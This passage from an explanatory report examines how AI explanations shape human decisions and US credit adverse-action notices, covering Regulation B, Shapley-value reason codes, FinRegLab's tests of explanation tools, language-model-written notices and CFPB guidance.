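| Entries the AI would reject | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| Entries the AI would pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |

Most of the effect came from the recommendation itself. The rationale mattered mainly when the AI rejected an entry on a subjective ground, such as whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. In those cases, evaluators followed the AI 12 points more often with a rationale than without one. Lane and colleagues stress that GPT-4's rationales were plausible text and not a record of how the model reached its recommendation. The extra agreement therefore doesn't show that anyone understood the model better.

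The versions of the study differ on whether decisions got worse. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a conference paper covering 3,002 decisions, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues found that both groups with AI outperformed people working alone, and that rationales added no further improvement. Wright quotes a later version in which recommendations improved decisions only when given without rationales. Rationales also led evaluators to reject more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The harm is therefore clearest when AI that gives reasons is compared with the same AI giving none.

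In one contrary finding, evaluators who clicked around the screen more were more likely to overrule the AI when it rejected an entry on a factual ground, especially if they had a rationale to read. They may have been using the rationale to check the AI, or sceptical people may simply click more.

Nobody in this study paid for a rationale, and a firm that judged the tool by its results would have had little reason to. A firm that mainly wanted its staff to agree with the software might have had more reason to pay. The evaluators worked with GPT-4 in spring 2024, and deferring to a more accurate model would lead to fewer mistakes.

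### From online participants to corporate buyers

These experiments have an advantage over evidence from regulated industries: no law obliged the participants to take an explanation, so any demand they showed was voluntary. But the participants were individuals with a few cents or a dollar at stake, and each of them chose the explanation, paid any price charged for it and used it. In a company, different people do these things. A purchasing team may buy a tool for loan officers, or a hospital may buy one for its clinicians, without ever having to read the output.

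The two weaknesses that Chan found probably apply to companies to different degrees. A bank can run a trial, compare its underwriters' accuracy with and without explanations, and correct the mistake that Prolific participants made. The effect on willful ignorance is harder to predict. Finding racial bias in its model would create a legal problem for the bank, which gives it more reason not to look. But regulators can punish it for not looking, and it employs model checkers whose pay need not depend on how many loans are repaid. Chan's results suggest that such staff would open explanations more often than colleagues on commission, and a bank could check this in its software logs.

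Those logs would measure use of explanations but not willingness to pay for them. To measure willingness to pay, a vendor would have to sell the same model with and without explanations, at different prices, to firms that aren't required to explain anything.

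## How a lender turns a refusal into a list of reasons

Participants in Chan's experiments could turn down an explanation, but since March 1977 US lenders have had to offer one to anyone they refuse credit. Under the law, the explanation is a short list of factors. A lender that uses a complex model must work out which of the model's many inputs belong on the list, and both the law and the methods of calculation leave it some choice.

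### The right to reasons

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the ban to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and gave applicants a right to reasons. The U.S. Code's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2021) gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender takes an adverse action, the applicant is entitled to the specific reasons for it. Adverse actions include refusing or withdrawing credit, changing the terms of an existing account, and refusing to lend on substantially the terms the applicant asked for. They don't include refusing more credit to a customer who is behind on payments under the same arrangement.

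A lender can send its reasons with the refusal or tell applicants they may ask for them. In the second case, applicants have 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to answer. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires less of lenders to larger businesses. Under CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a firm with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it requests them in writing.

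The two purposes described earlier, discouraging discrimination and helping applicants improve their credit or correct errors, appear in the Senate report on the 1976 amendments, which the Fifth Circuit quotes in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983). The report's examples of useful reasons were an applicant's "short residence in the area", a recent change of job and an "already over-extended financial situation". Congress also expected that requiring reasons would help competition among lenders, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). An applicant who knows why one lender refused could, for example, look for another that gives that factor less weight.

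Terry Fischl's case shows how a notice can fail in most of these ways. In 1980 Fischl, a 27-year-old with two sales jobs, applied to the lender GMAC to borrow $12,000 towards a BMW. GMAC refused because his credit history was short and he had never kept up monthly payments as large as the car would require. Its letter gave the reason as "credit references are insufficient". GMAC had also obtained a credit report, which wrongly listed one of his current jobs as past employment and a good Sears account as only an inquiry. The letter marked the section on outside information "disclosure inapplicable", so it didn't tell him there was a report to correct.

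GMAC argued that its wording resembled "insufficient credit references", a reason on the sample checklist of the Federal Reserve Board, which wrote Regulation B at the time. The trial court agreed, but the Fifth Circuit did not. A GMAC employee had admitted that many things could fall under the phrase, and the judges found that Fischl could not use it to improve his application, correct his record or guard against discrimination. They sent the case back to the trial court to consider damages. By then, Fischl had telephoned GMAC, learned the real reasons and borrowed the $12,000 from a local bank at a lower rate.

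### What a lender may leave out

Regulation B requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or fell short of its qualifying score. The official commentary limits this duty. It sets no number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. It also doesn't require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted, as in the "length of residence" example given earlier.

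The second limit conflicts with the Senate report, whose examples included the direction of the problem, such as a *short* residence or an *over-extended* budget. The Federal Reserve Board had adopted the limit by April 1983, and the judges in Fischl's case quoted it in the opinion where they found GMAC's letter too vague. A lender may therefore write "length of credit history" without adding that the history was too short, but can't use "credit references" to cover several different problems.

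The CFPB's commentary is much stricter about accuracy. A lender that scores applicants may list only factors that its system scored. It may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even one such as "age of automobile" that the applicant will not see as relevant to repaying a loan. When a lender uses both a score and human judgement, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses, the notice must give the officer's reasons. If a bankruptcy triggers automatic refusal, the notice must give the bankruptcy as the reason.

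The law requires a kind of fidelity, one of the three tests of understanding, because the factors a lender names must be the real ones. It requires less on the second test, whether the recipient can use the explanation. An applicant who reads "length of credit history" can guess that the history was too short, but not by how much or whether a longer one would have changed the decision.

### A second list from the credit bureau's score

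The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires another notice when the lender has relied on a credit report. The Fifth Circuit explained that its purpose is to let people find out what information a credit bureau holds on them. The lender must name the bureau, disclose any credit score it used, and tell applicants that they have the right to get a free copy of the report and to dispute errors in it. The lender must also state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it.

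The score comes with its "key factors". U.S. Code's *§ 1681g. Disclosures to consumers* defines these as everything that lowered the person's score, listed in order of effect, and limits the list to four. If the number of recent credit inquiries is a key factor, it is included even as a fifth item.

These key factors explain the bureau's score, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires reasons for the lender's decision. If a lender refuses someone because of a low credit score and an unstable income, the key factors might be missed payments and heavy card use, and the applicant would not learn from them that income mattered. The CFPB therefore does not accept the key factors in place of the lender's own reasons, although one form can list both.

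According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *ECOA and FCRA Adverse Action Notice Overview* (2025), the credit reporting duty also covers insurers that deny or cancel a policy and employers that turn down a candidate, but it protects only consumers, not businesses.

### Finding the reasons in a scorecard

Even with a scorecard that anyone can read, the lender has to compare the applicant with somebody else to choose the principal reasons for a refusal, because 20 points may be poor for one factor and excellent for another.

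The commentary describes how a lender can compare a refused applicant either with applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, or with all applicants. In each case, the principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the group's average. The table uses invented figures for two factors, card utilisation (the share of a person's credit limit that they have used) and length of credit history.

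| | Card utilisation | Length of history |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 30 |
| Average for those who just passed | 45 | 42 |
| Shortfall against those who just passed | 25 | 12 |
| Average for all applicants | 30 | 48 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 10 | 18 |

The applicant's main problem is utilisation when compared with people who just passed, but length of history when compared with everyone who applied. Neither answer is wrong. They differ because many applicants in this example have long histories but heavily used cards, so the refused applicant's utilisation is not far from normal for all applicants, though it is far from what is usual for approved applicants.

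The regulation allows both comparisons and any other method that gives results substantially similar to either of them. This standard is generous, because the two comparisons can produce different top reasons. A lender with only two factors would probably list both, so its choice of method would affect only their order, but when there are 30 factors and room for four, that choice can determine which reasons the applicant sees.

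The comparison with people who just passed seems more useful to someone hoping to reapply, because it measures how far the applicant was from approval. But a list of factors leaves out how much has to change. Suppose the pass mark is 85 and the applicant has 50 points. Raising the utilisation score to 45 would bring the total to only 75, so someone who pays off a card because of the notice could still be refused.

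### Sharing out the blame in a complex model

A scorecard adds up separate points for each factor. In a model built from hundreds of decision trees, the effect of one factor can depend on another, so no factor has a fixed number of points to compare. Many lenders and vendors use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1951 to divide the proceeds of a game among its players. In a credit model, they divide the predicted risk of default among the factors.

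The method starts with an applicant at some baseline, such as typical values for every factor. It then switches the factors to the real applicant's values one at a time and records how much each switch changes the risk. Since the result can depend on the order, it averages over all possible orders. For factor i, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of factors that leaves out i, including the empty group, and n is the number of factors. The term v(S) is the predicted risk when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest stay at the baseline, so the last bracket is what factor i adds to the predicted risk when it joins S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the factors in which exactly the factors in S come before i.

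A hypothetical model estimates the risk of default at 5% for a baseline applicant, 9% for one with high credit utilisation only, 7% for one with a short credit history only, and 20% for one with both. The applicant has both, so the method has to divide the extra 15 percentage points between the two factors.

| Order of switching | Points added by utilisation | Points added by short history |
|---|---|---|
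| Utilisation first | 4 | 11 |
| History first | 13 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 8.5 | 6.5 |

The two shares add up to exactly 15, which is one advantage of the method. The lender lists utilisation first and length of history second.

The list doesn't show that most of this applicant's added risk comes from the combination of the two factors. Alone, high utilisation would have added 4 percentage points and a short history 2. The other 9 points arise only when the two occur together, and the Shapley method assigns half of them to each factor. Because fixing either factor would also remove those 9 points, lower utilisation would reduce the applicant's risk from 20% to 7%, and a longer history would reduce it to 9%. If the lender refuses anyone above 10%, either change would be enough to avoid refusal.

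A different model could produce the same list. Suppose high utilisation adds 8.5 points and a short history adds 6.5, with no interaction. The applicant's risk is again 20% and the Shapley values are identical, but lower utilisation leaves the risk at 11.5% and a longer history at 13.5%, so neither change alone gets the applicant below 10%. Even an applicant who saw the exact Shapley values, which no rule requires the lender to disclose, could not tell which model had produced them.

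The difference matters because applicants can change some factors much faster than others. A person might pay down a credit card in a few months, but can lengthen a credit history only by waiting. Under the first model, the first applicant could ignore the history and reapply soon, but couldn't learn that from the notice.

Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025), a white paper from a company that sells credit models to lenders, calls Shapley's mathematics the only defensible way to explain such models. It warns against an older technique called drop one, in which the lender resets one factor, leaves the others unchanged and measures the change in the score. In the two-factor example, drop one gives utilisation 13 points and history 11, a total of 24 when there are only 15 to explain. Drop one can also miss a cause. If either factor alone were enough to raise the risk to 20%, resetting just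 one would change nothing, so both would get zero. The Shapley method would give each 7.5.

Yet the applicant in the original example would most like to have the figures 13 and 11, because they show how far the risk would fall if one problem were removed. The Shapley method is better at dividing responsibility for a score, but drop one is sometimes better at predicting what a change would achieve. Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, but it doesn't specify whether a "reason" is a factor's contribution to the score or a change that would have helped.

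The older scorecard methods are a special case of the Shapley method. On a scorecard, a factor adds the same number of points whatever order the factors are added in, so its Shapley value is the gap between the applicant's points and the baseline. Using the average of those who just passed as the baseline gives 25 and 12 again, and using the average of all applicants gives 10 and 18. This supports the view in *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* that good Shapley explanations are broadly in line with the methods in the commentary. Shapley explanations also share the problem of choosing whom to compare the applicant with.

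### From model inputs to standard phrases

A model's inputs are often too many and too technical to list in a notice. In one of Zest AI's examples, an invented applicant called Marie has 5 delinquencies in the last 30 days, 7 in the last 60 and 10 in the last 90. The model uses all three counts, but the notice gives a single reason, "Recent Delinquencies". Such a standard phrase is a reason code. A typical system produces the list in four steps:

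1. It calculates how much each input raised or lowered the applicant's risk.
2. It combines the inputs that belong under the same heading.
3. It ranks the headings and keeps the few that raised the risk most.
4. It prints the reason code for each heading.

Each step can go wrong, even if the software does every calculation correctly.

Correlated inputs, which tend to rise and fall together, cause problems in the first two steps. Suppose the earlier model has two nearly identical measures of utilisation and treats utilisation as high if either is high. Its predictions for the applicant stay the same, but the Shapley values change because whichever measure comes second in an order adds nothing.

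| Treatment of utilisation | Utilisation's share | History's share |
|---|---|---|
| One measure | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Two measures, ranked separately | 3.5 each | 8 |
| Two measures, shares added afterwards | 7 | 8 |
| Two measures, switched together as one factor | 8.5 | 6.5 |

A duplicate column has moved history to the top of the list of reasons. Adding the two shares together afterwards doesn't restore the original order, so the software has to treat the two measures as one factor from the start. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective*, some of whose contributors worked for the lender Discover, recommends grouping strongly correlated inputs in this way to make explanations more consistent and notices more meaningful.

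Correlated inputs cause another problem when the software switches them one at a time. If it sets Marie's 90-day count to zero but leaves her 30-day count at 5, the model scores a person who has missed payments in the last month but none in the last three months. No such person can exist, so the model was never trained on one and its output may be meaningless, but the software still includes that output in the average.

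The choice of baseline affects the first step too. In the two-factor model, suppose the lender compares the applicant with people who also have high utilisation but have long histories. Their risk is 9%, which leaves 11 points to explain, all of them attributed to history. Utilisation drops off the list of reasons, even though lowering it would cut the applicant's risk by 13 points. A lender could choose such a baseline deliberately or get it by accident from a software package's default settings.

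Grouping inputs under one heading partly solves the problem of correlation but causes other errors. Suppose the heading "credit history" covers the age of the oldest account, which added 6 points to an applicant's risk, and the number of accounts paid on time, which subtracted 5. The heading's total is only 1 point, so it drops off the list. But the age of the account may have been the largest single reason for the refusal, and the commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason. A narrower heading would have kept that reason on the list. However, if every input has its own heading, four versions of the same reason can fill the notice.

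The last step fails when the phrase is too broad for the factors behind it, as in Fischl's case. It also fails when no phrase fits, as happened to Earnest's employees, whose drop-down menu was incomplete. A lender can catch some errors in the earlier steps by changing the factors behind a reason and rerunning the model, but this doesn't test whether an applicant will understand the phrase.

### The CFPB's two circulars

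Regulation B was written when lenders used scorecards and loan officers. As more lenders adopted complex models, the CFPB issued two circulars, which are policy statements addressed to the federal and state agencies that enforce consumer finance law.

The first, Circular 2022-03, appeared on May 26, 2022. In it, the CFPB said that a lender must give specific reasons even when its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them, and that not understanding its own model is no defence. A lender therefore may not use an algorithm that prevents it from giving accurate reasons. In a footnote, the CFPB described post hoc explanations as approximations of a model and said that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations, which "may not be possible with ...".

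The footnote was probably the most valuable sentence in the document for a company selling explanations, because it implied that lenders needed something better than a plausible list. In its white paper, Zest AI agreed with the CFPB's criticism of approximations and applied it to LIME, a rival method that explains a complicated model by fitting simple straight-line models to it. Zest AI argued that its own Shapley-based methods analyse the model itself. The distinction is fair but limited. The shares of 8.5 and 6.5 are exact for the chosen baseline, but they fit two models that would call for opposite advice, so exactness does not show whether a lender has found the reasons that matter.

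The second circular, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), dealt with the wording of notices. If the real reason wasn't on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms, lenders could not choose the closest item instead. Auto Remarketing's *CFPB gives guidance when using AI & other tools for credit underwriting* quotes Rohit Chopra, the agency's director at the time, as saying, "There is no special exemption for artificial intelligence." If an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender believed the profession predicted income. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague as well, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods.

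The American Bar Association's *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI* recommended that lenders revise their contracts so that they could vet models built by other companies. In January 2025 the CFPB published a report on its examinations of lenders that used credit scoring models. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025), the report contained the agency's clearest directives yet on several issues, including how lenders derive reasons from machine learning models. The CFPB wanted lenders to test and validate those reasons rigorously. The blog added that, to its knowledge, nobody in the industry had ever claimed an exception for advanced technology.

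### What the withdrawal changed

Four months later, on May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among them. According to WBK's *CFPB Withdraws Numerous Prior Guidance Documents*, the agency said that some of its past guidance had departed from the statutes or had burdened firms without the public consultation that a formal rule requires. It said it would issue guidance in future only where necessary and where doing so reduced the burden of compliance. The withdrawal was not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), because the agency was still reviewing which documents to keep.

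The withdrawal did not change the legal duty to give reasons. America's Credit Unions told its members in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* that the documents were not regulations and never had the force of law. Circular 2023-03 itself stated that circulars impose no legal requirements on outside parties. Apart from the more detailed interpretations, most of what the two circulars demanded came from the statute, Regulation B or the commentary, all of which stayed in force.

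| What the circulars told lenders | Basis outside the circulars |
|---|---|
| Give specific and principal reasons, whatever the technology | Statute and Regulation B |
| Name the factors actually scored, even surprising ones | Official commentary |
| Do not tick the nearest box on the sample form | Commentary on the sample forms |
| Be able to validate post hoc explanations | None explicit, though reasons must be accurate |
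| Do not describe a refusal based on profession as one based on income | None explicit, though reasons must be specific |

The fourth row matters most for the market in explanations. A lender must still give accurate reasons, and it probably can't know they are accurate without checking them. But its federal regulator no longer tells it in writing to validate the output of its explanation software. In the earlier example of a firm choosing between a hollow document and a real investigation, the fine is unchanged, but the firm may now expect fewer and less thorough inspections.

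The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the agency's commentary that August still required accurate, specific reasons and still allowed both scorecard comparisons. Applicants can also sue, as Fischl did, and other federal regulators and state attorneys general can bring cases. Massachusetts, for example, reached its settlement with Earnest two months after the CFPB withdrew the circulars.

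## Whether credit reasons are accurate, understood and used

A lender must give accurate reasons for refusing credit, but when it uses a complex model, those reasons usually come from software whose output is hard to check. FinRegLab, a US non-profit that studies financial technology, tested such software with researchers from Stanford's business school. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, an update of an April 2022 version. They knew of no other public, independent evaluation of commercial tools for this purpose. JPMorgan Chase, a large lender, helped fund the study.

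### The tools and the models

Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers did not disclose which company produced which result. All the tools explained the same models, which the researchers trained on the credit records of Americans who had applied for a credit card in 2011 or 2012.

| Model | Inputs | Accuracy (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
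| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| Gradient boosting | 652 | 0.871 |
| Large neural network | 652 | 0.860 |

The AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The researchers selected 3,000 applicants with a predicted default risk above 10% and treated them as refused. Each tool had to name the four inputs most responsible for each refusal. Five of the companies did this, and the researchers added four versions of free, open-source software. Six of the nine tools used SHAP, a software package that estimates Shapley values, and three used LIME.

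The credit bureau that supplied the data hid the names of some inputs, so nobody could translate the results into reason codes. The evaluation therefore could not catch errors that arise after the software produces its results, such as Earnest's incomplete menu or GMAC's vague phrase.

### Testing reasons without knowing the true ones

Nobody fully knows why a model with 652 inputs refused someone, so the researchers measured fidelity indirectly. In one test, they looked for the applicant most similar to the refused one on the four named inputs. If the model accepts that similar applicant, something other than those four inputs must have mattered. In the other test, they improved the refused applicant's four inputs and reran the model to see whether it would approve them. The table gives average results for the two complex models.

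| How the tool chose the four inputs | Neighbours the model accepted | Applicants approved after the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

The best four tools clearly found inputs that mattered, while LIME did little better than chance. Two other SHAP tools did worse than the best four because they ranked inputs by the size of their effect, whether it helped or hurt the applicant. A long credit history that had strongly helped an applicant could therefore appear as a reason for refusal. With one of these two tools, the model accepted 24% of the neighbours.

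LIME did poorly on complex models, but on the logistic regression, improving the inputs it chose got 16% of applicants approved, against 9% for the four best SHAP tools. LIME uses straight-line approximations, which suit a model that is already close to a straight line. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), a paper by researchers at Wells Fargo, warns that such approximations can fail when refused and approved applicants are far apart.

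The open-source tools did not perform significantly better or worse than the commercial ones. One free tool was among the best four, and two of the five commercial tools were in the weaker group. A lender could therefore pay for a tool that gives worse reasons than a free one. It would not be able to tell from the reasons themselves, since even four randomly chosen inputs can look plausible on a notice. Vendors may still be worth paying for their support, speed or credit model, none of which this test measured.

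### Why good tools name different reasons

Even the four best tools often picked different inputs for the same applicant. On the complex models, any two of them had an average of 1.8 of their four inputs in common, compared with 2.4 on the logistic regression. This is partly because some inputs are near-duplicates. For example, one tool might pick payments 30 days late and another might pick payments 60 days late.

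Blattner and colleagues conclude that accounting for broader families of inputs and the correlations between them removes most of the disagreement. Their counts only partly support this. Grouping inputs into 14 kinds, such as loan balance or credit utilisation, raised the overlap from 1.8 to 2.25. Grouping them by type of loan raised it to 3.1, but there are only four types, so tools can easily agree by chance. On the logistic regression, pairs of LIME tools shared only 1.1 inputs but 3.6 loan types.

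Tools can also disagree because "principal reason" has more than one defensible meaning. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine the Wells Fargo method, which uses Shapley values. In their example, high card utilisation and a short credit history together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 points each to utilisation and history, so a notice limited to two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet lowering utilisation alone would remove 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor.

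Two standard tests of fidelity give opposite results for that notice. One measures how much of the score the named factors produce by themselves, and the other measures how much of it disappears when those factors are corrected.

| Reasons on the notice | Score from these factors alone | Score left after correcting them |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| Late payments and utilisation | 3 | 2.5 |

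The Shapley notice does better on the first test because its two factors account for 5.5 of the 9.5 points. The alternative does better on the second because correcting its factors leaves a lower score. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice between such tests has to depend on the purpose of the notice. Because the notice is meant to show applicants where they fell short, Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing each applicant with someone who only just qualified. They find no equally clear answer on how to treat factors that act together.

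The choice of model matters even more than the choice of tool. When the best SHAP tools were used to explain the gradient boosting model and the large neural network, the two lists for the same applicant shared only 30% of their inputs, although the models were almost equally accurate. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on equally good models, reports that such conflicts are common. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that they do not prove the models work differently inside, because the explanation method may cause part of the difference. Still, an applicant whom two lenders refuse could receive two accurate notices with little in common. Each would describe one lender's model, though the applicant might reasonably have hoped to learn about their own finances.

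### From reasons to advice

Although the law does not require it, the companies also had to suggest changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each refused applicant approved within a year.

| Model | Average number of changes suggested | Applicants approved after making them |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% |
| Gradient boosting | 62 | 36% |
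| Large neural network | 137 | 27% |

One tool got 98% of applicants past the gradient boosting model, but it needed an average of 235 changes per applicant. Another got everyone past the logistic regression with four changes, but about half of those changes were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data.

These figures probably make the task look harder than it is for a typical applicant. Some of the 3,000 were very far from approval, and one action can improve many inputs at once. Paying off a card, for example, changes its balance, its utilisation and several averages. But an action can also make other inputs worse, since someone who pays off a card with a personal loan then owes that money on the loan.

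For about a third of applicants, a company's suggested changes also included none of the four inputs it had given as reasons for the refusal. A lender that wants to tell applicants both why they were refused and what to do next may therefore need two separate calculations, but the law gives it a reason to pay for only one of them.

### When a language model writes the notice

Language models could write much more detailed notices. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) includes an explanation telling the applicant that the main problem was asking for 48 months to repay, when approved applicants had asked for about 18. A reason code might mention only the length of the loan.

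The researchers gave five language models the three inputs with the largest SHAP values for each of 100 refused applicants in a set of German loan records from the 1970s. They checked whether each explanation correctly described an input as helping or hurting the applicant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 98% of the time, GPT-4.1 93% and GPT-4o mini 61%. Across this and three other datasets, the two most expensive models gave the most faithful explanations.

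Most of the errors were believable. In the German data, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, but GPT-4o mini always presented it as a weakness. Across all the datasets, 86% of the errors about direction presented a favourable input as a reason for the adverse decision. A lender could prevent many of these errors by giving the language model only the inputs that raised the applicant's risk. The SHAP tools that ignored direction had the same fault, so a careless lender could make the mistake with both the SHAP tool and the language model.

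GPT-4o mini also identified the main factor correctly for 90% of men but only 65% of women, because it tended to name the checking account whether or not that was the main factor. The credit model did not use the applicant's sex. Newer language models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a lender that sends many notices has a reason to choose a cheap model. Applicants can't tell from a fluent explanation that it is wrong.

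### What lenders and cardholders report

A correct reason doesn't help an applicant who can't understand it. CNNMoney reported in 2014 on a survey of 200 lenders by VantageScore Solutions, which develops credit scores. Only 10% of the lenders thought their customers understood reason codes well, and more than three-quarters worried that customers did not understand the notices. One code read, "Your worst bankcard or revolving account status is delinquent or derogatory." This meant the applicant had made a card payment at least 30 days late.

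The survey recorded lenders' opinions and did not test consumers. It covered the codes that accompany a credit score, which differ from a lender's own reasons. VantageScore had an interest in the result because it had recently launched a website explaining the codes. Still, lenders have little reason to exaggerate the failings of their own notices. A third of them said clearer language would help, but the companies that develop the scores usually write the phrases, so lenders could not simply rewrite them.

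In an October 2025 survey of 2,199 cardholders by the research firm PYMNTS Intelligence and Elan Credit Card, 63% did not clearly understand how issuers decide to change a credit limit (PYMNTS, *63% of Cardholders Don’t Understand Credit Limit Decisions*). This survey did not test whether people understood notices either. Many respondents had never been refused an increase, and someone can understand a notice without knowing how the issuer makes its decisions.

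In the survey, 31% of customers denied a higher limit used the card less and 19% stopped using it. Unlike most refused loan applicants, these people were still customers, so the issuer could lose their business. PYMNTS attributes these losses to poor communication and reports that 30% of refused customers felt more positive when the issuer explained clearly. But the refusal itself could have driven customers away, and people who already like their bank may be more likely to call its explanations clear. An issuer could test this by randomly sending refused customers either a clear notice or a standard one and comparing their later spending. The experiment would also estimate how much clearer notices are worth to the issuer, which neither survey does.

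More detail doesn't always make a notice clearer. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) describes a hypothetical model that gives late mortgage payments much more weight when the mortgage is $200,000 than when it is $50,000. A notice that mentioned both the late payments and the balance would describe the model better, but the applicant might respond by paying down the mortgage and falling behind on other loans.

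### What supervisors check

Supervisors have focused on whether the reasons lenders give are true and specific, as the CFPB did in its January 2025 report on examinations and Massachusetts did with Earnest. Officials can check this against a lender's records, but they would have to ask applicants whether they understood a notice.

Lenders had little guidance even on accuracy. In its 2022 circular, the CFPB told them to validate their explanation tools but, as FinRegLab notes, did not discuss how to do so or how accurate the tools had to be. A lender could choose a test that its tool passed, and the example from Shanklin and colleagues shows how much the choice of test can matter.

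Examiners could use the neighbour test to be stricter with little extra work. They would need only the applicants' data, the model's decisions and the list of reasons, and could run the test without opening the model. In the earlier illustration, inspectors recognised only 5% of hollow documents. With the test, they should recognise far more if the explanations come from a tool that does no better than chance. The test would not catch a bad translation of explanations into reason codes.

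### Whether the notices achieve their purposes

Supporters of the notices expect them to help people correct errors, to discourage discrimination and to keep lenders from using models that nobody can explain. The evidence differs for each of these effects.

The notices most dependably help applicants correct errors by telling them that they can see and dispute their credit report. This helps even if the explanation software is wrong. Accurate reasons also suggest where in the report to look. But if the utilisation figure in the example from Shanklin and colleagues were a mistake, and the notice listed late payments and inquiries instead, the applicant would look in the wrong part of the report.

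The notices can discourage discrimination only if the stated reasons are the real ones. Otherwise, a lender could hide discrimination behind an innocuous reason. Even accurate notices would mainly deter deliberate discrimination. A model that doesn't use race as an input can still refuse minority applicants more often, and a list of four ordinary factors will not reveal this.

Explanations turned out to be a poor remedy for that problem. Blattner and colleagues also asked the companies to find fairer versions of the credit models. Some companies removed the few inputs that contributed most to the gap between groups, which made the models noticeably less accurate and hardly any fairer. Automated searches through many alternative models produced versions that were both fairer and more accurate than these. The searches compare models by their results, so a lender can use them without understanding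 why a model treats groups differently. A lender that wants fairer models may therefore benefit more from buying such a search than from buying explanations.

The notices' main effect has probably been on which models lenders use. Blattner and colleagues report that many lenders have avoided machine learning, or limited it in ways that lose much of its value, because they were unsure they could understand the models well enough to trust them and comply with the rules. The notice requirement is only one of those rules, though among the most direct.

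Whether lenders lose much accuracy as a result is less certain. The logistic regression's AUC was 0.05 below that of gradient boosting. But companies also built six models of their own for the study. One used only 20 inputs and a design meant to be easier to interpret, and another restricted most inputs so that an increase could push the predicted risk in only one direction. All six had AUCs between 0.844 and 0.871, so neither of these two can have been more than 0.027 behind the best of the six. None of the models had the months of refinement a real lender would give them, which might change the gaps. If the gaps stay small, tools that explain opaque models may compete mainly with models that need less explaining.

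## What happened to US demand when the rules were loosened

In April 2026, US regulators loosened two sets of rules that had given lenders a reason to examine their models. On April 17, bank supervisors replaced their guidance on checking models. On April 22, the CFPB issued a rule that narrowed Regulation B's ban on discrimination. If lenders had been paying for analysis only because of these rules, their spending on it should have fallen, and two vendors told a federal court that it had. Lenders still had to give refused applicants reasons, so the changes test demand for related products more directly than demand for the reasons themselves.

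### Checking models under the 2011 guidance

Model validation is independent checking that a model is sound, performs as intended and is used within its limits. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on it in April 2011, which the Federal Reserve published as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), also a bank supervisor, adopted the guidance in 2017.

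The OCC (2011), in its copy of the guidance, divided validation into three parts: judging whether the model's design, data and assumptions made sense, monitoring the model while the bank used it, and comparing its predictions with what happened. Banks were to review each model at least once a year and to validate the models they bought as well as those they built.

A bank can do outcome testing, which compares a model's predictions with results, without knowing how the model works. But this testing can miss faults that recent results have not exposed. For example, a model may rate the home-equity borrowers described earlier as low-risk, even though their reliability depends on a strong economy. A validator who asks why the model rates them this way could find the fault before a downturn.

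The OCC warned that people who use a model are less likely to question a result that benefits them, so it said validators should generally have no stake in whether a model passed. Chan later found a similar bias among participants who shared the lender's interest in repayment. The OCC also said validators should have explicit authority to challenge a model's developers. One sign of their influence was a record of models that the bank had changed because of their findings. An examiner who looked for such a record would be applying the third test of understanding, which is whether anyone changes a model or a decision because of an explanation.

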